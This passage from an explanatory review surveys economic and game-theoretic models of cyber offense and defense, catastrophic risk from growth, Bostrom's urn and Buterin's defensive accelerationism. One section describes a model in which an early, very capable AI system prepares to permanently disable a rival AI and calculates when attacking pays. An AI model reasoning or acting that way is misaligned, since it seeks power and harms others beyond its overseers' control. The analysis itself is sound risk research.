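When $R$ is below 1, an extra unit of defense has the larger effect. The second term is the contribution of erosion.

The table assumes that the attacker has not yet invested ($a = 0$), that $h'(0) = 0.5$ and $\delta_0 = s = 1$, and that the attacker's first investment reduces the defender's effectiveness at a rate of 0.5 per unit. The ratio then simplifies to $R = 0.5(1+d) + 0.5d$. The table also assumes an initial breach risk of 50 percent.

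| Defender's investment, $d$ | Chance of a breach | First term of $R$ | Erosion term of $R$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 33% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 25% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

$R$ rises from 0.5 at $d = 0$ to 2.5 at $d = 2$. Half of this increase comes from diminishing returns to defense, since each new unit adds less than the one before. The other half comes from erosion, because the attacker now has two units of defense to wear down.

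Defense spending can reduce risk even when $R$ is high. Here it has halved the chance of a breach, even though the next unit of attack would now have 2.5 times the effect of the next unit of defense. $R$ also leaves out prices. If a unit of defense cost a fifth as much as a unit of attack, the defender would still get twice as much effect from each extra dollar as the attacker at $d = 2$.

Bono then lets both sides choose their investment by weighing its cost against what they stand to gain or lose. A defender who already invests, and whose breach risk is below 50 percent, responds to stronger attacks by investing more, which offsets part of the added risk. Suppose new tools double the strength of attacks, $h$, on a system with a low breach risk. The risk roughly doubles if the defender keeps its spending the same, but rises by only about 41 percent if the defender adjusts its spending. If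 the tools also halve the defender's effectiveness, $\delta$, the risk doubles even after the defender adjusts. These figures apply when the defender finds some investment worthwhile both before and after the change.

Bono proves that at most one equilibrium has both sides investing, provided that investment in attacks has diminishing returns and effectiveness does not erode too quickly. Erosion in proportion to $1/(1+\beta a)$, where $\beta$ is a constant, meets the second condition, but exponential erosion may not. If the model has only one equilibrium of any kind, the two sides reach it from any starting point by adjusting gradually. A defender who starts late reaches the same long-run position but suffers more breaches on the way.

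### Sharing signals across attack surfaces

Large organizations have to defend email, cloud accounts, laptops and much else. Bono treats each of these as a separate attack surface and supposes that the defender has a limited capacity to process evidence from them. In the harshest case, ten surfaces each get a tenth of that capacity. Evidence from one surface may also help to detect attacks on another, and a parameter $\gamma$ measures how much, from 0 for no help to 1 for full sharing. With $N$ surfaces and no AI investment yet on either side, the ratio is

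$$R_0 = \frac{h'(0)\,N}{\delta_0\,s\,[1+\gamma(N-1)]}.$$

With the numbers from the earlier example, $R_0$ without sharing is 5 for ten surfaces and 50 for 100 surfaces. With full sharing, $R_0$ is 0.5 regardless of the number of surfaces. Partial sharing at $\gamma = 0.5$ keeps $R_0$ below 1 however many surfaces there are.

The total risk of a breach still grows with the number of surfaces. Suppose each surface has an initial breach risk of 1 percent and the defender invests $d = 2$. With full sharing, the chance that at least one surface fails is about 3 percent for ten surfaces and 29 percent for 100. Without sharing, the chances are about 8 percent and 63 percent. Sharing keeps defense worthwhile as an organization grows, but reducing the number of surfaces lowers the risk further.

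Bono proves the result about $R_0$ for identical surfaces, treating $\gamma$ as given and leaving out the cost of raising it. Two further claims have weaker support. The first is that a defender who connects signals well enough will push attackers from complex attacks on several surfaces to simpler attacks on one. The proof assumes most of this conclusion, because it assumes that complex attacks are worthwhile when the defender cannot connect signals and stop being worthwhile when it can. The second is that organizations spend too much on their own protection, partly because it redirects attackers to others, and too little on sharing signals with each other. Bono conjectures this but has not derived it from a model with many defenders. Sharing signals also has a limited effect on attacks through a compromised supplier, because it can help detect what the intruder does next but cannot stop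 the initial compromise from spreading.

### Finding flaws or repairing damage

Investment in defense can prevent a compromise or shorten it. Majumdar and Chavan (2026) distinguish these effects in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*. They first show that finding and fixing flaws eventually eliminates all possible attacks if their number is finite, every remaining attack keeps some minimum chance of discovery, repairs work, and later updates do not undo those repairs.

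How long this takes depends heavily on whether one repair stops many attacks. Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks and each round of testing tries one at random. If each repair stops only the attack that prompted it, the defender needs about 7,500 rounds on average to stop them all. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and one repair stops a whole family, the defender needs about 29 rounds on average. If new attacks keep becoming possible, the defender can eventually stop each one but never reach a point where all possible attacks are stopped.

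Majumdar and Chavan then turn to spending. The defender first chooses $m$, the rate at which it finds flaws, and $\mu$, the rate at which it repairs a compromised system. The attacker observes both and chooses its search effort, $a$. With $k$ for the productivity of that effort, the attacker finds a usable flaw first with probability

$$p = \frac{ka}{ka+m}.$$

This is the ratio form again. A compromise lasts $1/\mu$ on average, and the attacker gains $v$ for each unit of time it lasts. If a unit of effort costs $c$, the attacker's expected profit is $vp/\mu - ca$. The first unit of effort is not worth its cost, and the attacker stays away, when

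$$m\mu \geq \frac{vk}{c}.$$

The defender can therefore deter attacks by finding flaws faster, repairing faster or both. If $v = 4$ and the other quantities are 1, the product $m\mu$ is 1, below the 4 that deterrence requires, and the chance of compromise is 50 percent. Doubling either rate lowers the chance to 29 percent, but doubling the repair rate also halves the length of each compromise. Doubling both rates raises the product to 4, which deters the attacker.

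Under this condition, technology can also increase risk by lowering the cost of attacking, $c$, even if it doesn't change how effective either side's effort is. If $c$ falls by half, the defender needs twice the product of discovery and repair to deter the attacker.

Whether deterrence is worthwhile depends on its cost. In the same example, if a compromise costs the defender 8 per unit of time, deterrence is the best policy only if an extra unit of the discovery rate costs at most 1 or an extra unit of the repair rate costs at most 0.25. Otherwise the defender does better to accept some attacks.

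Majumdar and Chavan compare a defender who can invest in both discovery and repair with one whose repair rate is fixed at 1. The table uses their settings, in which an extra unit of discovery costs 0.6 and an extra unit of repair costs 1.2. Total cost is the defender's new spending plus expected loss.

| Cost of attack, $c$ | Defender's options | Discovery rate | Repair rate | Chance of compromise | Expected time compromised | Total cost |
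|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | Discovery only | 1.39 | 1 | 79% | 0.79 | 6.57 |
| 0.125 | Both | 1 | 2.40 | 73% | 0.30 | 4.10 |
| 0.25 | Discovery only | 2.78 | 1 | 58% | 0.58 | 5.73 |
| 0.25 | Both | 1.21 | 2.30 | 58% | 0.25 | 3.71 |
| 0.6 | Discovery only | 6.67 | 1 | 0% | 0 | 3.40 |
| 0.6 | Both | 3.65 | 1.83 | 0% | 0 | 2.58 |

A defender that can also invest in repair never does worse than one that can't, since it could leave the repair rate at 1. When attacks are very cheap, it puts all its new money into repair. At an attack cost of 0.25, both defenders have the same chance of being compromised. The one that can invest in repair spends more, but shorter compromises reduce its expected loss by more than the extra spending. At an attack cost of 0.6, both defenders deter the attacker, but the one that can invest in repair pays about a quarter less.

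Majumdar and Chavan used illustrative parameters, not ones fitted to data on real attacks. The advantage of repair also depends on the assumption that harm grows the longer a compromise lasts. That assumption fits a stolen password that someone can cancel. But if an intruder does all the damage in the first minute, faster repair prevents no harm and does not reduce the attacker's gain.

### When timing decides the outcome

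The models so far compare levels of effort, but the outcome can also depend on who is ready first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, study a case in which one very capable AI system appears before a rival and could permanently disable it. The first system needs a time $T_A$ to prepare an attack, and the second needs $T_D$ to prepare a defense, but the second starts later by a lag $T_L$. The attack succeeds if

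$$T_A < T_L + T_D.$$

If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defense takes 20, and the defender starts 15 days after the attacker, the attack is ready on day 30 and the defense on day 35. The attack succeeds even though the defense takes less time to prepare. If the defender starts only five days late, the defense is ready on day 25 and the attack fails. The defense lag in this model is $T_L + T_D - T_A$, where $T_L$ is the defender's delay in starting, $T_D$ is the time needed to prepare the defense, and $T_A$ is the time needed to prepare the attack. The attack succeeds whenever this lag is positive.

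The later system has a much harder time attacking. It succeeds only if $T_A + T_L < T_D$, so its attack must be faster than the leader's defense by more than the lag. This reintroduces the first-mover advantage, which Garfinkel and Dafoe keep separate from the offense-defense balance.

Nobody knows these times in advance, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also treat them as uncertain. In one of their examples, the lag averages 15, attack time 30 and defense time 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. The attack then has about a 0.3 percent chance of success. If the average lag doubles to 30 and nothing else changes, the chance rises to about 75 percent.

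They argue that defense probably takes longer than attack, partly because work on computer security suggests that offense has the advantage when both sides invest little. This does not follow, because an advantage in return on investment means that extra effort shortens attack time more than defense time. Defense could still take less time than attack.

An attacker that could win might still hold back. Suppose it values victory at 10, peace at 4 and a failed attack at 0. It attacks if it thinks its chance of success is above 40 percent. If retaliation lowers the value of a failed attack to −10, the attacker needs a chance above 70 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that a system unsure whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself, because its attack is less likely to work and a rival may strike first. They built the model for rival AI systems and think other models better suit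 a conflict between AI and humanity.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee study a longer race in which capabilities build up over time. The defender steadily removes opportunities for catastrophic attacks, while the attacker opens new ones faster as it becomes more capable. If the attacker starts weak and the defender has already removed many opportunities, the attacker's capability declines and the danger fades. If the defender starts in a worse position, the attacker's capability grows without limit. Early investment can therefore change the long-run outcome, whereas in Bono's model with a single equilibrium it changes only the losses before equilibrium. This is partly because Nagaraj and Lee keep the defender's investment constant, while Bono lets it respond.

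Nagaraj and Lee also estimate the cost of detection that keeps pace with an attacker whose capability grows at a constant rate. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the present value of the total cost is ten times as high when the attacker's capability grows by 9 percent a year as when it does not grow, and it rises without limit as growth approaches 10 percent. Removing an opportunity for attack costs the same at any growth rate, but only because they assume that a single payment removes it permanently.

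### How far the results depend on the formulas

Much of the rise in $R$ in Bono's example comes from the way defense enters the formula. Replacing $1+\delta(a)ds$ with $e^{\delta(a)ds}$ removes that source of diminishing returns and lowers $R$ at $d = 2$ from 2.5 to 1.5. The erosion term is still 1.0, because it comes from the assumption that attackers can wear down defenses.

Whether defense can deter attack completely also depends on the formula. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, the first unit of attack has a limited return, so a strong enough defense can make it unprofitable. In the more general ratio form with an exponent $r$ below 1, the return per unit of effort grows without limit as effort approaches zero, so no finite defense can stop the attacker from making some effort. In Bono's model, a strong defense can make AI investment unprofitable for the attacker, but conventional attacks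 continue. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's sharp threshold likewise depends on treating success as certain on one side and impossible on the other.

In three models (Bono; Ebel and Mitra; Majumdar and Chavan), better defense can increase attackers' effort before reducing it. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, if the repair rate is fixed, attack effort peaks when the defender finds flaws at a quarter of the rate needed for deterrence. The number of attempted attacks can therefore rise while defense is improving. Faster repair doesn't increase attack effort in this model, because it reduces the attacker's reward without making the race to find flaws closer.

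In the models of Bono, Majumdar and Chavan, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, better defense lowers or leaves unchanged the most that a given attacker can expect to gain, because it makes none of the attacker's possible plans more likely to succeed or more rewarding. Society as a whole may still be no safer, because the attacker may have other targets.

Faster defense also reduces losses in all three models, though by very different amounts. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a few days can determine whether the defender survives. In Bono's, a late defender suffers extra breaches for a while and then reaches the same equilibrium as an early one. The delay is tolerable if the breaches are thefts a company can recover from. If any of them could be catastrophic, the delay permanently raises cumulative risk.

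## How does the balance decide whether growth raises or lowers catastrophic risk?

In strategic models, attackers and defenders choose how much effort to make given the technology they have. Economic growth changes that technology over time, usually improving it for both sides. Whether growth raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on how much it improves each side's technology and how much each improvement affects the risk.

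In a lecture the Australian Treasury published in May 2026, Andrew Leigh treats the probability of extinction as rising with $A$, the stock of potentially dangerous capability, and falling with $D$, the stock of defensive capacity. For engineered pandemics, $A$ includes cheaper DNA synthesis and $D$ includes rapid diagnostics. For advanced AI, $A$ includes more autonomous models, and $D$ includes monitoring and institutions willing to slow deployment when warning signs appear. A whole society builds up these stocks, so they differ from the effort of one attacker and one defender. $A$ also covers dangers without an attacker, such as a pathogen escaping from a laboratory.

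### A simple hazard formula

Leigh does not choose a particular function. A simple one, which serves here only as an illustration, is

$$h = h_0\,A^{\varepsilon}D^{-\beta}.$$

Here $h$ is the hazard rate, $h_0$ is its value today, and $A$ and $D$ both start at 1. The exponent $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly dangerous capability $A$ raises the hazard, and $\beta$ measures how strongly defensive capacity $D$ lowers it. If $\varepsilon = 1.5$ and $\beta = 1$, offsetting a 1 percent increase in $A$ takes about a 1.5 percent increase in $D$. The balance parameter in this formula is the size of $\beta$ relative to $\varepsilon$. It doesn't determine how fast $A$ and $D$ grow.

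If $A$ grows at a rate $g_A$ and $D$ at a rate $g_D$, the hazard changes at the rate $\varepsilon g_A - \beta g_D$. When this is negative, the hazard fades quickly enough to leave some chance of surviving indefinitely:

$$S = e^{-h_0/(\beta g_D - \varepsilon g_A)}.$$

When it is zero or positive, the hazard never fades, so a catastrophe is eventually certain. The table uses a starting hazard of 0.2 percent a year.

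| $\varepsilon$ | $\beta$ | Growth of $A$ | Growth of $D$ | Yearly change in hazard | Long-run survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3% | 4% | −1% | 82% |
| 1 | 1 | 6% | 8% | −2% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 3% | 4% | +0.5% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 3% | 5% | −0.5% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 3% | 4% | −0.5% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.33% | 4% | −0.5% | 67% |

When the exponents are equal, doubling both growth rates raises the chance of survival from 82 to 90 percent, because the hazard falls twice as fast. When $\varepsilon$ is 1.5, the same growth rates of 3 and 4 percent make catastrophe certain. The last three rows show changes that each raise the chance of survival to 67 percent: defensive capacity grows faster, each addition to it achieves more, or dangerous capability grows more slowly.

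Proposals to favor defense often do not separate faster growth of $D$ from a change in how much danger each addition to $D$ offsets. A government that doubles its budget for defensive research may achieve the first without the second. Likewise, evidence that defenders are catching up in spending or skill does not show that the balance has moved toward them.

Leigh says that biological risk "worsens if A grows faster than D." In the illustrative formula, this is exactly right only when the exponents are equal. In the third row, defensive capacity grows faster than dangerous capability, and the hazard still rises. If instead $\varepsilon$ were 0.5 and $\beta$ were 1, dangerous capability could grow 6 percent a year and defensive capacity only 4 percent, and the hazard would fall by 1 percent a year.

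Faster growth on both sides magnifies whichever trend already exists. In the third row, the chance that a catastrophe has happened reaches 50 percent after about 200 years. Doubling both growth rates shortens that to about 150 years, while stopping all growth lengthens it to about 350. Stopping growth would only delay a catastrophe, because the existing hazard would continue.

With constant exponents, doubling both stocks multiplies the hazard by $2^{\varepsilon-\beta}$ whether the stocks are small or large, which rules out the offensive-then-defensive scaling in Garfinkel and Dafoe's models. In a contest with that pattern, $\varepsilon$ would appear to be larger than $\beta$ at first and smaller later, so measurements from the early period would overstate the long-run risk.

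Leigh expects dangerous capability to outgrow defense because of how people and governments make decisions. Future generations would lose the most from extinction, but they cannot vote or pay for protection. Safeguards in one country protect every other country, so each country has a reason to let others pay for them. Companies earn profits from new capabilities, while much of the value of a safeguard goes to rivals and to people not yet born. Policymakers may also underestimate a risk with no track record, and they get little credit for disasters that never happen. These arguments concern the growth rates of $A$ and $D$, but Leigh doesn't estimate either rate or the exponents.

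### Earlier models of growth and safety

Economists had already studied how much growth a society should give up for safety. *Life and Growth* (Jones 2016) starts from the observation that some technologies save lives while others threaten them. One version of its model resembles Russian roulette. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formulation of that version, each proportional advance in technology carries the same chance of catastrophe, however quickly it happens. Nobody can develop a defense, so the only protection is to stop advancing.

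Whether people would choose to stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value to them as they get richer, which economists measure with a number, $\gamma$. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar to the consumer falls by half if $\gamma = 1$ and by about 65 percent if $\gamma = 1.5$. With $\gamma$ above 1, the society in the Russian roulette model eventually becomes rich enough that a little more consumption is not worth the risk of losing everything, and it stops.

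In a more detailed version of Jones's model, inventors can work on ideas that raise consumption or ideas that save lives. As people get richer, the value they place on staying alive can rise faster than their consumption, so they move researchers and money toward safety. Jones concluded that the best rate of consumption growth may be well below the feasible rate. This version has no offense-defense balance, because mortality depends only on spending per person on saving lives and consumption itself does not create danger.

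Leopold Aschenbrenner added one. Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft of *Existential Risk and Growth* uses the hazard function

$$\delta_t = \bar\delta\,C_t^{\varepsilon}H_t^{-\beta},$$

where $C$ is total consumption, $H$ is the total output of safety goods and $\bar\delta$ is a constant. Safety goods range from pollution control to treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. The form is the same as in the illustrative formula, with consumption in place of dangerous capability, so the balance parameter is explicit. Aschenbrenner presented the model as a formal version of Bostrom's differential technological development.

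If a fixed share of workers and scientists always works on safety, consumption and safety grow at the same rate, and the exponents $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ determine whether the hazard rises or falls. If total output in both sectors grows 3 percent a year, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\beta = 1.2$, the hazard falls by 0.6 percent a year. With the two exponents swapped, it rises by 0.6 percent a year, and catastrophe is eventually certain. If they are equal, the hazard stays constant and catastrophe is still certain, but later. Aschenbrenner described $\varepsilon - \beta$ as the fragility of the world.

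This difference measures how an increase in the size of the economy alone affects catastrophic risk. Aschenbrenner used totals instead of amounts per person because the danger of a nuclear winter, for example, depends on how many weapons exist, not how many there are per person. Earlier studies of catastrophe had implicitly set the difference to zero by assuming that a constant share of income could always buy the same protection.

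Once people can change the share they spend on safety, catastrophe is no longer inevitable when $\varepsilon > \beta$. If $\varepsilon = 1.5$ and $\beta = 1$, safety output has to grow more than one and a half times as fast as consumption for the hazard to fall. A society that grows richer and values life more may be willing to spend enough on safety to achieve this. The hazard then rises while people are still fairly poor and falls once they spend heavily on safety. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and some had also found it in pollution. Carl Sagan called the dangerous middle the "time of perils". If $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\beta$ by too much and research runs into sharply diminishing returns, society can't bring the hazard down however much it is willing to spend on safety.

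Aschenbrenner's 2020 version concluded that faster growth during the time of perils raises risk at first but improves the chance of surviving in the long run. Matt Clancy explains why in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of science against biological risk. Each year may be more dangerous, but society spends fewer years in danger because it gets rich enough to turn to safety sooner. Clancy also points out that growth is not bad in itself in Jones's richer model. Inventors can work on either growth or safety, and safety becomes the better use of their time.

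### Moving faster along a fixed path

Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell later rebuilt the argument. The December 2024 version of their paper starts with a model that has no policy and no separate defensive sector. The hazard depends only on the overall level of technology, $T$. At each level, the hazard is the net result of dangerous abilities, such as engineering pathogens, and protective ones, such as developing vaccines. The model therefore includes an offense-defense balance only implicitly, in whether the hazard rises or falls from one level to the next.

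Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add up the hazard over levels of technology instead of over years:

$$H = \int \frac{h(T)}{v(T)}\,dT,$$

where $v(T)$ is the speed at which society passes through level $T$. Greater speed means less time at each level and so a smaller total.

Suppose that, at its present speed, technology will pass through a 50-year stage with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, then a 50-year stage with a hazard of 0.5 percent a year, and then become perfectly safe. The cumulative hazard is 0.3, and the chance of survival is 74 percent. Doubling the speed throughout cuts the cumulative hazard to 0.15 and raises the chance of survival to 86 percent. If society doubles its speed only in the first stage, it reaches the more dangerous second stage 25 years early, but its chance of survival still rises from 74 to 76 percent. People alive at the time would see the hazard jump sooner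 and might well conclude that the acceleration had been a mistake.

If the later levels never become safe, an eventual catastrophe is certain at any speed, so acceleration cannot make it more likely. Stopping at the first stage also makes catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that sends the world back to 1924. The yearly hazard might be much lower than today's, but people would face the nuclear standoffs again, and repeating the shock enough times would presumably end in disaster.

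This result holds only if every technology that affects risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard is the level of dangerous technology multiplied by a second factor, which falls in inverse proportion to the square of elapsed time regardless of technology. If technology grows with the square root of time, the cumulative hazard is finite. If it grows with time to the power of 1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and survival is impossible. Similarly, in the first row of the table above, raising the growth of $A$ from 3 to 4 percent while $D$ still grows at 4 percent cuts survival from 82 percent to zero.

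A funder who speeds up one field faces the situation in the counterexample. Li Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* describes Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model as one-dimensional, because it covers the speed of technology but not its direction. A funder therefore cannot use the result that faster is safer to choose which technology to speed up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that, for pandemics, targeting particular technologies may well reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

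### How wealth can bring the hazard down

So far nothing in the model explains why later technology should be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner supply a reason by adding a planner who can give up consumption for safety. The technology level $T$ now sets the most that people could consume, and the planner lets them consume a share $x$ of it. The rest is the cost of safety, which includes bans on risky production methods as well as spending on services such as pandemic detection. With $k$ as a constant, and with $a$ and $b$ in place of the paper's own exponents, the hazard is

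$$h = k\,T^{a}x^{b}.$$

If $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, and people always consume everything they can, doubling technology doubles the hazard. If they instead keep consumption at its old level and put the whole gain into safety, $x$ halves, $x^b$ falls to a quarter, and the hazard falls by half.

Such a choice lowers the hazard only if $b$ is greater than $a$, so the difference between them acts as an offense-defense parameter, though the paper does not present it as one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that $b$ is greater, reasoning that otherwise society could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to zero, which would also destroy civilization. This assumption sensibly restricts the analysis to cases where policy matters, but it also presupposes that society can afford an adequate defense, which is much of what someone worried about offense-dominant technology would dispute.

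In a poor society, consumption is precious and the future is worth relatively little, so the planner adopts risky technologies as they come. Past a certain level of wealth, the planner starts to cut $x$, and the hazard eventually falls. How far it falls depends on $\gamma$:

- If $\gamma$ is above 1, the hazard shrinks exponentially and long-run survival is possible. With $\gamma = 1.5$, each doubling of consumption eventually reduces the hazard that the planner tolerates by about 29 percent.
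- If $\gamma$ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is elapsed time. This is too slow, and the total still grows without limit.
- If $\gamma$ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant positive level.

The planner discounts the future, by 2 percent a year in the paper's main simulation, and has no special concern for distant generations. Safety improves because it is a luxury that richer people buy more of.

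The simulation begins in 1949, around when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and sets $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and $\gamma = 1.5$. Technology grows 2 percent a year. The hazard is about 0.1 percent a year at present, peaks just under 0.2 percent about 25 years from now, and eventually declines by 0.4 percent a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. In the long run, consumption grows only 0.8 percent a year because the planner spends most of the gains from technology on safety. The chance of surviving from the present on is about 65 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose several of these numbers to make the hazard curve easy to see, and they took the present hazard from a figure in Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics, so the 65 percent is not a forecast.

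In the model, if technology jumps ahead by ten years today, the hazard immediately rises by 22 percent, but society skips ten years of exposure, and the chance of survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points. An acceleration that people expect may also help, because a richer future gives the planner more to protect and a reason to tighten safety policy now.

When $\gamma$ is 1 or less, survival is impossible, and acceleration can do harm by making catastrophe come sooner. A society that stopped at a very low level of technology might face so little hazard that it could expect to last an extremely long time, while one that grew quickly would soon face the higher constant hazard that the planner tolerates when $\gamma$ is below 1.

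### When the danger comes from change itself

The risk considered so far depends on society's current state, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner call it state risk. Nuclear arsenals are an example, since they can lead to war in any year that they exist. Other dangers come from developing or introducing something new. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this transition risk by making the hazard also depend on the speed of technological development, raised to a power $\zeta$.

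Doubling the speed over a given stretch of technology halves the time spent on it but multiplies the hazard per year by $2^{\zeta}$, so the stretch as a whole becomes $2^{\zeta-1}$ times as dangerous. That makes it about 30 percent less dangerous if $\zeta$ is 0.5, equally dangerous if $\zeta$ is 1, as in Jones's Russian roulette, and twice as dangerous if $\zeta$ is 2. $\zeta$ might exceed 1 if simultaneous experiments interact, or if experiments come too quickly for anyone to monitor them all.

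A planner who responds to the added danger can change this result. Once the planner has begun to give up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as $\zeta$ is below $1 + b/(\gamma-1)$, which is 5 when $b = 2$ and $\gamma = 1.5$. Before then, the limit is still 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates the effect because, in their model, one sacrifice protects against every experiment under way at the time. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works like that, but safety equipment doesn't because every laboratory needs its own.

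In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner combine state risk and transition risk and ask which growth rate minimizes cumulative risk. They find that this rate is typically positive and "may easily be high." Below it, faster development raises both consumption and the chance of survival, so there is no trade-off between the two. According to a passage of the paper reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's commentary, faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The safest rate is then finite, but it remains above zero as long as any state risk exists.

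A made-up case shows how this works. Suppose that the next stretch of technology takes 100 years at today's speed, that existing dangers add 0.2 to the cumulative hazard over that time, and that new experiments add 0.05, with $\zeta = 2$. At $m$ times today's speed, the total is

$$H = \frac{0.2}{m} + 0.05\,m.$$

The chance of surviving the stretch is 65 percent at half today's speed, 78 percent at today's speed, 82 percent at double and 78 percent at four times. If the experiments instead added 0.8 at today's speed, the safest speed would be half of today's.

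A positive safest growth rate does not settle whether the world should speed up or slow down. Someone who thinks new technologies cause most of the danger can accept the paper's whole argument and still favor slower growth than today's. 2PM concluded from the paper that only speed reduces exposure when danger exists, a much stronger claim than the one in the passage it quotes.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for speed also depends on safety policy being reasonably good or becoming so. They write that slowing technology reduces cumulative risk only if a policy failure is "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefit of reaching safer policy sooner. They cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that existing policy is far from optimal, even for a government that discounts the future at conventional rates. Leigh's account of why nobody pays enough for safety supports the same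 conclusion.

How much a policy failure matters depends on what eventually ends it. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 percent a year and rises 2 percent a year with technology, until strict regulation removes it after 50 years. The risk over that period is about 8 percent. Now suppose technology grows twice as fast. If regulation comes when society reaches a certain level of technology and wealth, it arrives after 25 years and the risk falls to about 4 percent. If it comes on the original date, because it depends on slow diplomacy or a change of generations, the hazard grows twice as fast for the full 50 years and the risk rises to about 15 percent. The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model behaves in the first way. Real governments probably do some of both. Rich countries do spend more on safety, but treaties don't clearly arrive sooner when inventions do.

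### Bostrom's urn

The growth models use one balance, or one smooth curve, for technology as a whole. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom instead treated inventions individually, as balls drawn from an urn that nobody can put back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it.

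Bostrom hypothesizes that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what he calls its semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things almost everyone opposes, states cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary enough that some want destruction. He imagines that physicists had discovered an easy way to make a nuclear explosion from common materials. By luck, nuclear weapons turned out to need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make.

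Each invention in this picture has its own offense-defense balance, and the worst balance can matter more than the average. A thousand inventions might include 999 that help defenders and one that lets any angry person destroy a city. The average would favor defense, but the world would still be in great danger.

Suppose each invention has a 0.1 percent chance of being a black ball that ends civilization. After 1,000 inventions, the chance of survival is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 percent. This chance is the same whether the inventions take 50 years or 500. Stopping after 500 inventions raises it to 61 percent, and so does halving the risk from each invention, for example by finding ways to stop small groups from using what they discover.

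If each invention makes the next one slightly safer, so that the chance of drawing a black ball from the urn falls by 1 percent with every draw, civilization has about a 90 percent chance of surviving an unlimited number of draws. This would resemble the falling part of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hazard curve. They and Bostrom can therefore agree about how risk adds up but disagree about whether later inventions will be safer.

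The table shows how speed affects survival under three assumptions about the same 1,000 inventions. In the second case, older dangers add a hazard of 0.2 percent a year until the last invention makes the world safe. In the third, there are no older dangers, and the chance that a new invention ends civilization falls by 1 percent a year because institutions improve.

| Inventions per year | Years needed | New inventions only | With older dangers | With institutions that improve over time |
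|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 37% | 25% | 65% |
| 10 | 100 | 37% | 30% | 53% |
| 20 | 50 | 37% | 33% | 46% |

Speed is irrelevant in the first case, helpful in the second and harmful in the third. People may therefore agree about how dangerous technology is but disagree about how fast it should develop. They may differ on how much of the danger comes from things that already exist, and on whether protection comes from more technology or more time.

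*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) addresses the same question for a period of rapid AI progress. Gan separates the hazard of having a capable AI model in use, which adds up month by month, from the hazard of training a stronger one, which adds up with each gain in capability. The distinction comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Slowing down spreads the same gains over more months, which increases the hazard from use and leaves the hazard from training unchanged. During a pause, only the hazard from use keeps adding up.

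On those terms alone, slowing down would only add risk. But in Gan's model, a laboratory can also use the extra months for safety research, which lowers the hazard of every later AI model. In one policy, the laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path while continuing safety research with the leftover computing power. With delay limited to 12 months, this policy cuts the probability of catastrophe from an assumed 75 percent at full speed to 8 percent. The benefit depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

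## What do defensive accelerationism and related proposals recommend?

In the growth models, speeding up every technology together can lower cumulative risk, while speeding up only the dangerous ones raises it. These results don't determine which technologies to speed up. Vitalik Buterin's defensive accelerationism (d/acc) favors technologies that make defense easier without giving more power to a central authority. Other proposals also recommend developing safer substitutes for risky technologies or limiting access to the most dangerous ones.

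### Buterin's argument

Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, presented d/acc as an alternative to effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to speed up technological progress in general. The argument has roughly five premises:

1. Technology has brought huge benefits, so delay is costly.
2. The pursuit of profit does not reliably lead to the safest technologies, so people have to choose a direction.
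3. Some technologies make attack easier and others make defense easier, and people can often tell which is which.
4. Where defense is easy, people are safer and free societies survive more easily.
5. Giving a small group control over dangerous technology is itself dangerous.

Buterin concludes that people should promote technologies that favor defense, particularly ones that work without a large central operator, and discourage technologies that favor offense.

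He supports the second premise with environmental history. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels improved after decades of research and funding. These cases show that people can redirect technology on purpose. In both, though, the damage came first and the repair took decades, which would be too late if a single breach could be catastrophic, as Bostrom feared.

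On the third premise, Buterin concedes that any sorting of technologies will be imperfect. He counts nuclear weapons as favoring offense and nuclear power as neutral, and he expects some technologies to play different roles at different times. He compares the idea to freedom, a principle people apply even though they disagree about hard cases. This reply is fair for air filters but less convincing for AI, which is dual-use and which Buterin considers fundamentally different from earlier inventions.

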